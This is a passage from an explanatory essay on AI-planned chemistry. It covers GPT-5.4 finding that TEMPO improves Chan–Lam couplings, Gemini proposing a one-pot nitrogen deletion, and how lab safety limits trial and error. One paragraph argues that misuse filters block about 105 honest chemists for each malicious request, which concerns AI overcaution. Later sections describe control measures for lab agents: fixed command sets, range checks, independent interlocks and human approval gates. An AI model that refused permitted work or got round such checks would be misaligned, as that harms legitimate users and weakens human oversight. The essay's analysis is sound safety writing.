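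A second experiment shows more clearly where calculation helps. The agents built a mathematical model of how liquid and gas travel through the tubing of an existing flow reactor. In twelve tests with travel times of 5–10 minutes, the model predicted the arrival time to within 1.4 seconds, an error of less than half a percent. These tests used plain solvent with the reactor's lamp off. Under expert supervision, the system then carried out ten runs of a light-driven reaction and measured the product by NMR. But it could not work out from camera images how far to lower a needle into a vial, and a human operator had to help.

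Bai and colleagues found that an agent's abilities depend on what it can observe in the laboratory. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether they had worked. The robot managed delicate insertions only after it could use force sensors, because cameras and the digital twin were not precise enough. Better reasoning would not have supplied the missing measurements. People also had to intervene when agents kept disagreeing with one another, and the group added speed limits and automatic stops because they could not rely on a model alone to operate safely.

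### Where the hand skill goes

Robots remove the need for some manual skills. Nobody at Toronto had to pipette into 96 wells by hand, and a robot in Berkeley can grind powders all night. But robots also shift much of the need for skill to the people who build, program and repair them. A student who once had to learn to load an HPLC (an instrument that separates mixtures) now has to understand why a robot's gripper slips off the drawer. Each new device normally needs specialists to learn its interface, write its program, plan the robot's movements and debug the result.

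Once a robot's movements have been worked out, a laboratory can copy them, which is impossible with a chemist's manual skill. The Toronto agents turned successful movements into ordinary computer scripts with force limits and instructions for recovering from errors, because letting the model reason through every movement was too slow. These scripts are a good example of Collins's argument that people could in principle make bodily skills explicit. But they apply only to similar equipment, and someone has to check them again if the layout changes.

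Automating a procedure saves time overall only if the laboratory repeats it often enough to recover the hours spent on engineering. If the engineering takes 200 hours and each run saves two hours of hand work, the laboratory breaks even after 100 runs. A company that makes thousands of similar compounds will save far more time than it spent, while a research group that changes its procedure after 20 runs will lose 160 hours. If agents could cut the engineering to 20 hours, the same group would break even after ten runs.

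Maintenance increases the number of runs needed to recover the engineering time. If each run also needs half an hour of repairs and cleaning, it saves only an hour and a half, so recovering 200 hours of engineering takes about 133 runs. The Toronto approach could therefore matter most to small laboratories with varied work, where automation has so far been hardest to justify. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time their system saves, and they say this is the next thing to find out.

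## Two reactions discovered by language models with a robotic laboratory

Two other projects in 2026 produced chemistry that drug researchers might use, whereas the Toronto group was only testing its laboratory. In both, a general-purpose language model proposed the idea and robots tested it, so the projects are the strongest evidence so far that the gap between reasoning and bench chemistry is not wide.

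Both projects ran on Maria, a platform from the company Molecule.one. It combines a robotic laboratory, the company's own reaction data, and AI agents that turn research ideas into instructions for machines and analyse the results. The language model that chose which ideas to try was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the first project and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the second.

### A coupling that loses its boronic acid

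Chan–Lam coupling joins an aromatic ring to a nitrogen atom. The ring comes from a boronic acid, the same class of compound that catalysed the amide synthesis, but this reaction uses it up. A copper catalyst binds the ring and the nitrogen compound and joins them, which leaves the copper in a form that can't repeat the reaction. An oxidant, normally oxygen from the air, restores the copper. Drug chemists like the reaction because copper is cheap and the mixture tolerates air and moisture.

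The Chan–Lam coupling works badly with primary sulfonamides, which contain the group SO₂NH₂ and are common in medicines. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues explain in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* that the sulfur group pulls electrons away from the nitrogen, so the nitrogen reacts slowly. Meanwhile, a faster reaction uses up the boronic acid. Oxidation replaces its boron with an OH group to give a phenol, which can then couple with more of the boronic acid. Chemists therefore often add up to three times as much boronic acid as the product needs.

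A stronger oxidant might restore the copper faster, but it might also destroy the boronic acid faster. TEMPO is a mild oxidant and a stable radical, meaning it has an unpaired electron but can be stored on a shelf. Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the reaction is named after, tried TEMPO with colleagues in early work on the coupling. It worked better than air only occasionally, though they tested just a few examples of each class of compound. Most chemists settled on air. Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO to develop the method.

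### How GPT-5.4 arrived at TEMPO

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists chose four to test in the laboratory. Experiments supported three and disproved one, although analysis of the other results was still under way in June.

OpenAI also published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, a summary of the reasoning behind the successful proposal. The summary rewrites and shortens the original reasoning, so it is better evidence of which ideas came up than of how the model reached them.

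GPT-5.4 began with greener solvents and then considered adding boric acid. It set sulfonamides aside at first because their products seemed hard to identify. It returned to them after finding that ordinary amines already had good methods, while older papers and patents contained only nineteen examples with primary sulfonamides. It also worked out that an instrument could tell a product with one new ring from a product with two by their masses.

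Chemists then asked the model to keep the sulfonamides and vary the conditions. It drafted eight successive plans covering copper salts, bases, oxidants and additives, and three of them included TEMPO. One plan describes TEMPO as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter", meaning that it was included to help learn how the reaction works and was not expected to increase the amount of product.

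Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, confirms this in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. He writes that the system was initially doubtful that TEMPO would help, and he thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have dropped TEMPO and missed the discovery. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, gives the model more credit. *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as saying that GPT-5.4 proposed the hypothesis that mild oxidants like TEMPO would help with yield and side products. Both men may be right about different moments, since the model revised its ideas many times, but the early drafts fit Jastrzębski's account better.

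The drafts are competent plans with matched controls. One deliberately keeps failed reactions in the follow-up to find out where the chemistry stops working. The model also caught its own mistake in an experiment that was meant to swap which ingredient was in excess but only changed the amount of one. This planning required wide reading and some sense of what a robot can dispense, but little mathematics beyond dilutions and counting combinations.

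### What 10,080 reactions showed

Maria tested 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids. It ran each of the 96 pairs under 53 sets of conditions in the first round and 52 in the second, for a total of 10,080 reactions. A chemist running three reactions each working day would need about 13 years to do that many. The reactions were so small that all of them together contained less than a seventh as many sulfonamide molecules as there were benzylamine molecules in the single amide flask. Even so, two sulfonamides and a boronic acid ran out between the rounds, and the company had to replace them with others.

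The first round compared ten oxidants. With copper at 10% of the amount of sulfonamide and no added oxidant, the mean yield was 12.2%. TEMPO raised it to 19.6%. Two other oxidants made little difference, and the remaining seven lowered the yield considerably, mainly by destroying the boronic acid.

GPT-5.4 analysed these results and proposed a second round focused on TEMPO. The best conditions used two molecules of TEMPO for each molecule of sulfonamide, with copper at 20%.

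| | Without TEMPO | With TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Pairs with a yield above 30% | 15 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Boronic acid lost to oxidation (mean yield of by-products) | 37.3% | 30.2% |

Both columns use the same amount of copper, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The company picked the best of 52 sets of conditions and reported its yield from the same data, which probably overstates the yield slightly. But the effect appeared in both rounds, and more TEMPO generally gave more product at most copper levels, so the effect is unlikely to be due to luck.

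The yields are rough because Maria estimates them from how strongly each product absorbs light, using calculated absorption values. An error in one of these values changes the yields with and without TEMPO by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The count of pairs above 30% is less reliable, because an error could move a product's yield across that threshold.

Maria also tried three relatives of TEMPO. One, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well, and it is cheaper and easier to wash out of the product. Its success also makes it less likely that an impurity in the TEMPO was responsible, as a palladium impurity was when an amine seemed to catalyse Suzuki coupling. Nobody has established why TEMPO helps. It may protect the boronic acid, but another close relative, 4-oxo-TEMPO, is also a stable radical and did much worse.

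The improvement is useful but modest. Of the 96 pairs, 60 still gave yields of 30% or less, and Rzymkowski and colleagues describe the reaction as strongly dependent on the substrate. Tim Cernak, a chemist at the University of Michigan who commented on the work for OpenAI, called the range of starting materials "nicely general", which seems generous given those yields.

### Fourteen repeats by hand

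Chemists then repeated the reaction at bench scale with 14 pairs. The quantities were still small, a few tens of milligrams of sulfonamide, but more than 500 times the amount in one of Maria's wells. For the first four pairs, they purified the products, confirmed their identity by NMR and measured the yields.

| Pair | Without TEMPO | With TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | 27% | 59% |
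| 3 | 49% | 42% |
| 4 | 36% | 99% |

The reactions without TEMPO contained four times as much copper, because that amount had worked best for them in the first round. This was a stricter test than using the same amount in both. But the chemists chose these pairs because they had given good results with TEMPO in the wells, so some success was to be expected.

The other ten pairs are more informative, since the robots had never used nine of the ten boronic acids. TEMPO increased the amount of product in eight cases, by up to about eighteenfold, but reduced it by more than three quarters in another. It helped with all seven electron-poor boronic acids and one of the other three, so a chemist can make a reasonable guess about when TEMPO is worth adding.

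Of the 14 pairs, 11 improved, and in eight the amount of product more than doubled. If TEMPO made no difference, at least 11 pairs would improve by chance only about 3% of the time. This is a real improvement in a reaction that chemists use, and it held when people ran the reaction by hand instead of with robots. It doesn't yet extend to manufacturing, although the original goal was a better industrial process.

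### What the chemists contributed

OpenAI calls the project near-autonomous. The table sets out who or what did each part.

| Stage | GPT-5.4 and Maria | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the research | Generated and ranked proposals; chose primary sulfonamides and mild oxidants | Wrote the prompts and the criteria for ranking; reviewed the best proposals after each of three phases and gave new directions; chose four to test |
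| Planning the experiments | Wrote the detailed instructions and proposed the second round | Corrected the instructions, ruled out the solvent DMSO and gave the final go-ahead |
| Executing | Ran 10,080 reactions | Prepared reagents and supplies, helped with basic laboratory operations and ran the bench-scale reactions |
| Confirming | Measured yields and looked for patterns | Purified products, recorded NMR spectra and wrote the paper |
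| Explaining | Suggested possible mechanisms | Discussed these in the paper but did not settle the question |

The largest correction was ruling out DMSO, which most of GPT-5.4's draft plans had used mixed with water. The chemists worried that DMSO would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison, using up part of each before the copper could. The results would then have depended on how fast each oxidant reacted with DMSO. TEMPO is mild and might have performed best anyway, so the correction may have kept the comparison valid without being necessary for the discovery.

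The chemists' instruction after the first phase probably mattered more. The model had been working on boric acid and fluoride, and it turned to oxidants only after they told it to keep the starting materials and explore other conditions. They did not mention TEMPO, but a different instruction could easily have led the model to investigate something else.

The project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June. The laboratory's robots could run 12,000 reactions a week, so they could have run all 10,080 in less than one week. Faster robots would not have shortened the project much, because most of the time went on other work, including the three other proposals, preparing materials and the bench work.

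### Deleting a nitrogen atom in one pot

The second project sought a new reaction rather than a better version of an old one. It started from a 2021 discovery by Mark Levin's laboratory at the University of Chicago, which found a way to delete a nitrogen atom from the middle of a molecule and join the carbon atoms on either side. Chemistry World's *Nitrogen deletion reaction offers ‘new way to think about molecular editing’* describes the reagent as an unusual electrophilic (electron-attracting) amide. It attaches a second nitrogen atom to the first, the two leave together as nitrogen gas, and the remaining carbon atoms bond. The method doesn't suit every molecule, but the group used it to edit the cancer drug lapatinib, according to UChicago News' *Building molecules like Tinkertoys?*.

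Gemini and Maria proposed making the nitrogen compound and deleting its nitrogen in the same vessel. An amine and an aldehyde first join through the nitrogen, a standard reaction called reductive amination. The reagent then removes the nitrogen:

R–CH₂–NH₂ + R′–CHO → R–CH₂–NH–CH₂–R′ → R–CH₂–CH₂–R′

R and R′ stand for the rest of each molecule. The nitrogen only holds the two halves together until a carbon–carbon bond can replace it. Suppliers sell a huge variety of amines and aldehydes, so a reliable version of this reaction would let chemists join many different pairs of fragments. Using one pot also avoids a purification step and some of the loss of material that makes long syntheses wasteful. However, everything left over from the first step is still in the pot during the second.

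Two accounts differ on who chose nitrogen deletion. InternetUA's *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті, вказує шлях до «інопланетної науки»* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives the more detailed account. It reports that people asked for a one-pot procedure and gave general advice, such as to consider promising new reagents, and that Gemini and Maria then chose nitrogen deletion themselves within three days. A shorter news report in Russian, *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут*, says that people set nitrogen deletion as the task from the start. The first account is more likely to be right because it draws on interviews and the project's own paper. If the second were right, the model would deserve much less credit for the planning.

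*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, a trade news report, notes that most of the product molecules have no exact match in two very large catalogues of molecules, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. This is weak evidence that the molecules are new, because such catalogues generally contain what familiar reactions can make, and they may list a close relative of a molecule they lack.

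### The ingredient that spoiled the first plan

The project started on 2 October. On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments with different pairs of starting materials, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots ran it two days later, and Maria's analysis took another six days.

The first step had worked in some of the experiments, but the nitrogen was still in place. Chemists tested the products and traced the failure to two incompatible ingredients that were present in nearly all 384 experiments. The team wrote that neither the people nor Gemini and Maria had noticed the incompatibility beforehand.

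One experiment had worked, however, and it did not contain the troublesome ingredient. The chemists ran a few more reactions by hand, then told the AI system to replace that ingredient and vary the other conditions. In the next automated set, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last runs, six of seven one-pot experiments gave the intended product. By 1 November the team had concluded that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials.

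Six successes in seven are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 99%, because the sample is so small. The 37 successes in 96 attempts are firmer evidence that the reaction is real, although that rate depends on which conditions and molecules the system tried.

A cautious chemist would have tried a handful of reactions before filling 384 wells, and would have seen the problem with the failed plan almost at once. The full screen wasted a lot of material, but it included the one successful well, which provided the clue that rescued the project. Eight wells picked at random from the plan would have included that well only about 2% of the time.

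The stages were more clearly separate here than in the TEMPO project. The AI system planned well enough to find a worthwhile reaction, the robots executed the plan as written, and people worked out why it had failed. They also reported that the AI had misinterpreted some of the papers it cited, and thought that more computing might fix some of these weaknesses. The misreadings did not stop the project because the experiments, unlike a written test, exposed a bad plan whatever the cause.

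### Chemical reasoning or a wide screen

Jastrzębski calls the TEMPO result "engineered serendipity". Chemists who can run only a few experiments have to test the ideas most likely to work, but a laboratory that can run thousands at once can also test some unlikely ones. If each of ten additives independently has a 10% chance of helping, testing all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one will help.

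His explanation needs a qualification. Testing all 96 pairs with and without TEMPO takes only 192 reactions, which fit on two ordinary plates, so seeing its effect did not require 10,080 reactions. The larger number mattered because it left room to test a candidate that the model had not predicted would work.

Testing 100,000 purchasable compounds as additives on all 96 pairs would take 9.6 million reactions, or more than 15 years at Maria's rate of 12,000 a week, so chemical knowledge was needed to reduce the candidates to ten. Still, a chemist could list ten oxidants without much difficulty, and TEMPO was already in Lam's papers. The model's more original step was probably to combine a neglected additive with a class of compounds that badly needed one.

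Reasoning deserves more of the credit in the second project. Trying a list of additives or varying the conditions of reductive amination would not have led to the idea of building a nitrogen compound and then deleting the nitrogen. A chemist who knew Levin's work could have had the same idea, and perhaps some did, but the model had it and turned it into a plan in three days. The screen then showed that two of the ingredients were incompatible, which reasoning had failed to reveal.

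Neither project isolated mathematical skill, since both models' training also included a great deal of chemistry. But the projects do weaken the argument that feedback from real reactions is too slow and noisy for AI to use. GPT-5.4 expressed doubt about TEMPO, then built the next round around it after receiving the data. Agents in simulated laboratories often failed to make this kind of revision. This was an easy case, though, because the results were averaged over 96 pairs. A result that depends on one odd peak from one flask would be a harder test.

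### Replication and a fair comparison

No laboratory outside the companies seems to have published a repeat of either reaction. It is too early to expect one for the nitrogen deletion, which Molecule.one announced only on 30 November. The TEMPO result has been public since June. Four outside chemists reviewed that paper and supported its novelty, but OpenAI itself describes independent replication as the stronger test.

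Repeating the experiments would not be difficult. Testing the 14 pairs with and without TEMPO takes 28 reactions of 18 hours each, which a chemist could run in ordinary glassware with purchased reagents, following the public procedures. Byrski told Buntz that there was no plan to release the raw data from the screen, so outsiders can't check the analysis of all 10,080 reactions.

Replication would show that the reactions work, but not whether the language models were needed, because the laboratory was unusual too. The nearest human comparison is *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model* (Gandhi, Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which chemists ran 3,904 small reactions of the same kind, primary sulfonamides with boronic acids. They did not report the benefit of TEMPO, but they had a smaller budget and were looking for good general conditions and a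 way of choosing among them. The comparison is also unequal because Rzymkowski and colleagues took their starting conditions from that study, so the model was building on the chemists' work.

A fair comparison would give chemists the same robots, number of reactions and broad request. A second group would use a language model, and a third would choose additives at random from a sensible list. Someone outside the groups would pick new starting materials for the final test and judge the results without knowing who had proposed what. If the chemists did as well as the model, the success would be mostly due to the robots, or to the number of experiments if the random choices also did nearly as well.

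One contest would not be enough. Three of GPT-5.4's four proposals worked, but with so few proposals, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Each group would need to test about 43 proposals to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 50%, at the significance level and power used in the calculations for the Active Site trial. If every proposal took 10,080 reactions, two groups would occupy Maria's laboratory for about 72 weeks. Measuring how much each proposal improved the yield, instead of only whether it worked, would shorten that time considerably.

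Such a trial would also have to count every attempt, because two successes in three attempts are stronger evidence than two in thirty. Many chemists don't report their failures, but OpenAI did disclose its disproved proposal.

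## Accident investigations and hazard tests: how safety limits experimenting

When all but one of the 384 wells in the first nitrogen-deletion screen failed, Molecule.one lost some reagents and about a week. Mathematicians whose proofs fail lose even less, and a programmer can usually run faulty code on an isolated machine and wipe it afterwards. Chemists can learn by trial and error only when the errors are harmless, which depends on what is reacting and how much of it there is. Some experiments are too dangerous to run just to see what happens, and investigators have written detailed accounts of cases where people ran one without realising it.

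### Why a bigger flask gets hotter

Many reactions release heat. If none of it escapes, the mixture warms by

ΔT = cΔH / C

where c is the concentration of the reactant that runs out first, ΔH is the heat released per mole, and C is the heat needed to warm a litre of the mixture by one degree. Engineers call ΔT the adiabatic temperature rise. Take a reactant at 1 mol/L that releases 100 kJ/mol in an organic solvent that takes up 1.6 kJ per litre per degree:

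ΔT = 1 × 100 / 1.6 ≈ 62°C

The same reaction in water would warm it by only about 24°C, because water takes up much more heat.

A hotter mixture also reacts faster. A rule of thumb in *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, is that the rate doubles with every 10°C rise. By that rule, a mixture that is 62°C hotter reacts more than 70 times as fast, as long as there is something left to react. Heat production rises exponentially with temperature, while heat loss through the vessel walls rises only in proportion to the temperature difference across them. If production overtakes loss, the reaction speeds itself up, which is called thermal runaway.

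Vessel size matters because the whole volume produces heat but only the surface loses it. The table gives figures for the reaction above in cube-shaped vessels.

| | 10 µL well | 10 mL flask | 10 L reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat released | 1 J | 1 kJ | 1,000 kJ |
| Wall area | 0.28 cm² | 28 cm² | 2,800 cm² |
| Wall area per mL | 28 cm² | 2.8 cm² | 0.28 cm² |

Scaling a reaction up from 10 mL to 10 L multiplies the heat it produces by 1,000 but the cooling surface by only 100. Suppose the small flask settles at 3°C above its cooling bath, which would give a chemist watching only that flask no cause for concern. To lose heat equally fast per litre, the large reactor would have to be 30°C above the bath, but at that temperature the reaction would run about 6.5 times as fast. With these numbers, the large reactor cannot lose heat as fast as the reaction produces it at any temperature, so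 it keeps warming until the reactant runs out or the liquid boils.

In LearnChemE's teaching simulation *Scale-Up of a Batch Reactor*, the peak temperature approaches the adiabatic limit as the reactor gets larger. According to the trade magazine Industria Química, this first temperature rise is often moderate and would cause no more than a scare by itself. The greater danger is that it may heat the mixture enough to start a different reaction.

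### T2 Laboratories and the untested six degrees

This happened at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a fuel additive. On 19 December 2007 its reactor exploded with the force of about 640 kg of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board, concludes that the only credible cause was insufficient cooling. The reactor's cooling depended on a single water supply with no backup.

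One of the owners, a chemist, had developed the process by running about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. The production reactor held about 9,300 litres, so if the two had the same shape, it had only about one twenty-first as much wall area per litre.

The chemist's tests never went above 193°C. When the Chemical Safety Board had the recipe tested in small sealed cells, a second reaction appeared above 199°C, between two ingredients that T2 had not meant to react with each other. It heated the mixture by about 1,300°C per minute and burst the cells. Running more test batches the same way would not have revealed this reaction, because they all stopped at least six degrees below the temperature where it appeared.

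There were warnings during production. The first full-size batch heated up unexpectedly and the fifth ran out of control. T2 kept changing the recipe instead of repeating a batch to find the cause, and later made the batches a third larger with no recorded hazard analysis. The explosion came in batch 175. Even if the earlier 174 batches had been identical and trouble-free, they would have been consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of explosion as high as 1.7% per batch. At T2's final rate of three batches a week, that chance would mean an explosion about every 20 weeks on average.

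Wider reading would not have supplied the answer either. The Board found little published about the process apart from old patents, which generally leave out dangers, and nothing specific about this hazard. A language model trained on every chemistry paper would have had no report of it in its training data. It might still have inferred that the ingredients could react if they got hot enough, and recommended a test. But T2 might not have acted on that advice. One of its consultants had already identified the need for a formal study of what could go wrong, and the Board found no evidence that T2 carried it out.

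Robots would prevent some accidents of this kind. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) reviewed 90 runaway accidents, and the recurring causes included operators forgetting to start the stirrer, forgetting to check the temperature, or using the wrong recipe. In one case an operator loaded 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient instead of 20, and three people died. A robot is unlikely to forget the stirrer, but it would still follow a wrong recipe if given one.

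### Texas Tech and the limit that students didn't know

The second accident happened at laboratory scale. On 7 January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring a new explosive compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. His research group was studying how to detect explosives, and its supervisors had set a limit of 100 mg per batch. He and a younger student had made about 10 g, a hundred times the limit.

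Accounts differ on whether the students knew about the limit. Kemsley (2010), in *Texas Tech Lessons*, reported that their adviser had told them not to exceed it. The Chemical Safety Board found in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* that the supervisors had told some students and assumed that senior ones would pass it on. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit, and they thought "very small amounts" meant 200 to 300 mg. The Board's account is probably more reliable because it draws on interviews with the people involved. In Collins's terms, the limit was relational knowledge. It could easily have been written down but wasn't, so an AI agent working from the laboratory's documents wouldn't have known it either.

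The students had a scientific reason for making more than the safety limit allowed. They needed enough material for all their measurements, and they worried that separate batches might differ. The limit therefore made it harder to confirm what they had made. One standard test drops a hammer on 15–20 mg at a time and needs several drops to give a meaningful result. The students had also found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed this would hold for 10 g.

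About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had mixed up units and made 30 g of an explosive. A supervisor immediately divided it into smaller portions, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups.

After the explosion, the universities in the research programme stopped their work on explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. A review board then recommended a limit of 500 mg, which can cause injury but not permanent injury, according to US Navy guidelines. Texas Tech set its own limit at 50 mg, enough for two or three hammer drops. At that limit, making 10 g would take 200 batches. A failed proof does not stop or restrict other mathematicians' work in this way.

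### Whether models notice hazards

An AI system that plans experiments should be able to recognise dangers like these. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of realistic laboratory situations. For each situation, the models had to list the hazards and predict the consequences of particular actions, a total of 3,128 open-ended tasks. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

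| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
| Multiple choice with images | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| Predicting consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |
| Identifying hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% |

Chemistry was among the weaker subjects. The models averaged 70% on naming common hazards but only 53% on noticing how someone might carry out the procedure wrongly. They also tended to focus on one dramatic danger and neglect others. This is consistent with MaCBench, where models were far better at naming equipment than at spotting hazards in photographs.

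The 67.9% partly reflects long answers. GPT-4o-mini listed more hazards than other models, so it matched more of those on the official list. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored higher than it did. A long list may be acceptable in a safety review, where missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm, but people stop reading warnings if most of them are irrelevant.

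If a procedure has five serious hazards and a model detects each one independently 68% of the time, it will find all five only about 15% of the time. At 95% per hazard, it would find all five 77% of the time, so even a very good model's answers would need a separate check.

These models are old, and reasoning has improved a great deal since. A newer test, *LABSHIELD* (2026), examined 33 models that can interpret images and found all of them well behind human experts. Reasoning models were more consistent and less likely to underestimate a hazard, which suggests that some general reasoning skill carries over to safety. But models designed to control robots had no clear advantage, and good multiple-choice scores didn't guarantee safe plans. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on either test. They would probably do better, but a high score would cover only hazards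 the test writers already knew about.

### Interlocks, reagent limits and approval

Laboratories can also limit the damage from a bad plan. *Safe-SDL* (2026) argues that traditional safety rules assume someone is present to notice trouble and step in. It describes a "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" between an AI system's command of language and its understanding of the physical world. An instruction to heat a flask to 120°C may be valid code and still be unsafe for the mixture in the flask.

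In 2026 Linjiang Chen, Xiaobo Li, Quan Lin and Jun Jiang proposed an "autonomy safety harness" for self-driving laboratories. According to the summary in *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the harness would connect what an AI system intends to experiments that machines can run, monitored actions, and evidence that people can trust.

PUDA does part of this. An agent can choose only from commands that engineers have written and reviewed, and it can't rewrite the control code during an experiment. Before anything moves, software checks that the command exists, no inputs are missing and every value is within its allowed range. For riskier actions, such as heating a reactor, the system can wait for a person's approval.

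Range checks can miss dangerous combinations of allowed steps. Adding 50 mL of a reagent and running without the stirrer for a minute may each be allowed, but doing both can leave a layer of unreacted material that reacts all at once when stirring resumes. Ren and colleagues accept that their system can't certify that the chemistry is safe, and leave this to interlocks, laboratory procedures and human review.

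An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless a condition is met, for example by cutting power to a reagent pump whenever the stirrer stops or the temperature gets too high. It works best when it doesn't depend on the agent's software, because then a mistake in the agent's reasoning can't override it. An interlock is much more effective when the pump adds the reagent slowly. If only 5% of the total is unreacted when the cooling fails and the interlock stops the pump, the earlier mixture would warm by about 3°C instead of 62°C.

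Laboratories use the same arithmetic to set limits on reagents. In the earlier example, a laboratory would allow no more than 0.32 mol/L to keep the adiabatic temperature rise below 20°C. But that calculation includes only the intended reaction, and a reaction nobody expected destroyed the plant at T2.

Human approval is harder to keep up as laboratories get faster. If a chemist spent two minutes on each of the 12,000 reactions that Molecule.one can run in a week, checking them would take 400 hours. People therefore tend to approve whole campaigns instead of single reactions. In the TEMPO project, for example, chemists reviewed the plan and ruled out DMSO.

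*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that works inside an approved campaign. The agent can interpret data and choose which samples to measure next, but it can't control the instrument directly or change the limits. In a screen of oxidants, it still identified the best oxidant and amount and noticed when samples had failed to transfer, so the restrictions evidently did little to hinder it. However, the agent was choosing measurements, and a bad choice of measurement is far less dangerous than a bad choice of reaction.

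*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safety will need more attention as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. A laboratory that runs one familiar reaction can set its safety limits once, but if an agent proposes a new reaction every day, somebody has to work out new limits for each one, which may itself require experiments.

### Laws, permits and refusals

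Legal limits also slow experimenting, but they don't match the danger very closely. US rules on preventing catastrophic chemical releases apply to listed toxic chemicals above set amounts, and to sites with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas in one place. The reaction step that exploded at T2 fell outside these rules, and T2's chemicals weren't on the list for the separate federal programme that protects neighbouring communities. In an earlier study of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals, the Chemical Safety Board found that more than half involved chemicals that neither set of rules covered. Texas Tech had modelled its safety plan on a federal laboratory standard that mainly concerns poisoning and other effects of exposure and doesn't require anyone to assess the risk of an explosion.

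Other rules affect what a laboratory can buy and throw away. Many countries require a licence for chemicals that people could turn into explosives, illegal drugs or chemical weapons, and suppliers may refuse customers they can't identify. Laboratories also have to label hazardous waste, keep incompatible types apart and pay a licensed contractor to remove it. An AI system can fill in the forms quickly, but it can't shorten the wait for a permit. A plan that depends on a restricted reagent may be useless to a laboratory without a licence.

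AI companies' policies also generally forbid help with chemical and biological weapons, and several companies use filters to block dangerous requests. The Active Site trial had to use models without the usual biology filters, so its results may not reflect the help an ordinary user would have received.

Such filters will block some honest chemists, since someone trying to prevent an explosion and someone trying to cause one may ask the same question. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones. It would then block about 105 honest requests for every malicious one. Such an imbalance is hard to avoid when misuse is rare, but it may be worth accepting if a blocked malicious request could have led to many deaths.

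Preventing accidents is a different problem from preventing misuse. Turner (2026) makes this point in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* about AutoDNA, a biology laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn ordinary requests into experiments with DNA. The laboratory could make something harmful even if all its interlocks worked. Turner notes that it still relied on human expertise, since people built it, prepared its reagents and dealt with some equipment failures, but the person requesting an experiment no longer needed that expertise.

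### When the reaction fits in a drop

The strongest objection is that robots can run reactions in sealed wells so small that failure hardly matters, and for heat this is correct. The 10 µL well in the table releases one joule, enough to warm a gram of glass by about 1°C, and it has a hundred times as much wall area per millilitre as the 10 L reactor. A laboratory could run thousands of such reactions without risking a significant thermal runaway. This is an advantage for AI systems that learn by trial and error, and it weakens the argument that safety must keep feedback scarce.

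Pressure doesn't shrink in the same way. If a half-full sealed vessel contains a reactant at 1 mol/L, and each molecule gives off one molecule of gas that stays out of the liquid, the pressure rises by about 24 atmospheres at room temperature whether the vessel holds 10 µL or 10 L. A small well that bursts does little damage by itself, but its contents escape, and a few micrograms of some very toxic compounds can harm a person. Somebody also has to open the plates, clean the machine and repair it when it jams.

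The wells are also filled from stock bottles, which may hold far more reagent than any well. At 100 µL each, 12,000 reactions a week use 1.2 litres of mixture, which ends up in waste containers. If a laboratory pours thousands of different mixtures together, it is running a new, unplanned reaction at bench scale.

The reply fails most clearly when someone wants to make a useful amount of the product. A small well stays cool even if the reaction would run away in a large reactor, so a successful screen does not show that the reaction is safe to scale up. T2's one-litre reactor was already too small to reveal the problem, which would be even harder to detect in a microlitre well.

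Chemists can test for hazards deliberately, though. The Health and Safety Executive recommends heating a few milligrams in an instrument that detects when the material starts to decompose, then running tests in insulated vessels that imitate a large reactor without cooling. It considers literature surveys and theoretical calculations useful but "no substitute for chemical hazard testing". Robots could probably do much of this work, and an AI system could schedule it for every promising reaction before anyone scales it up. But the insulated tests need more material than a microlitre well provides, so someone has to make the first larger batch before knowing exactly how it will behave.
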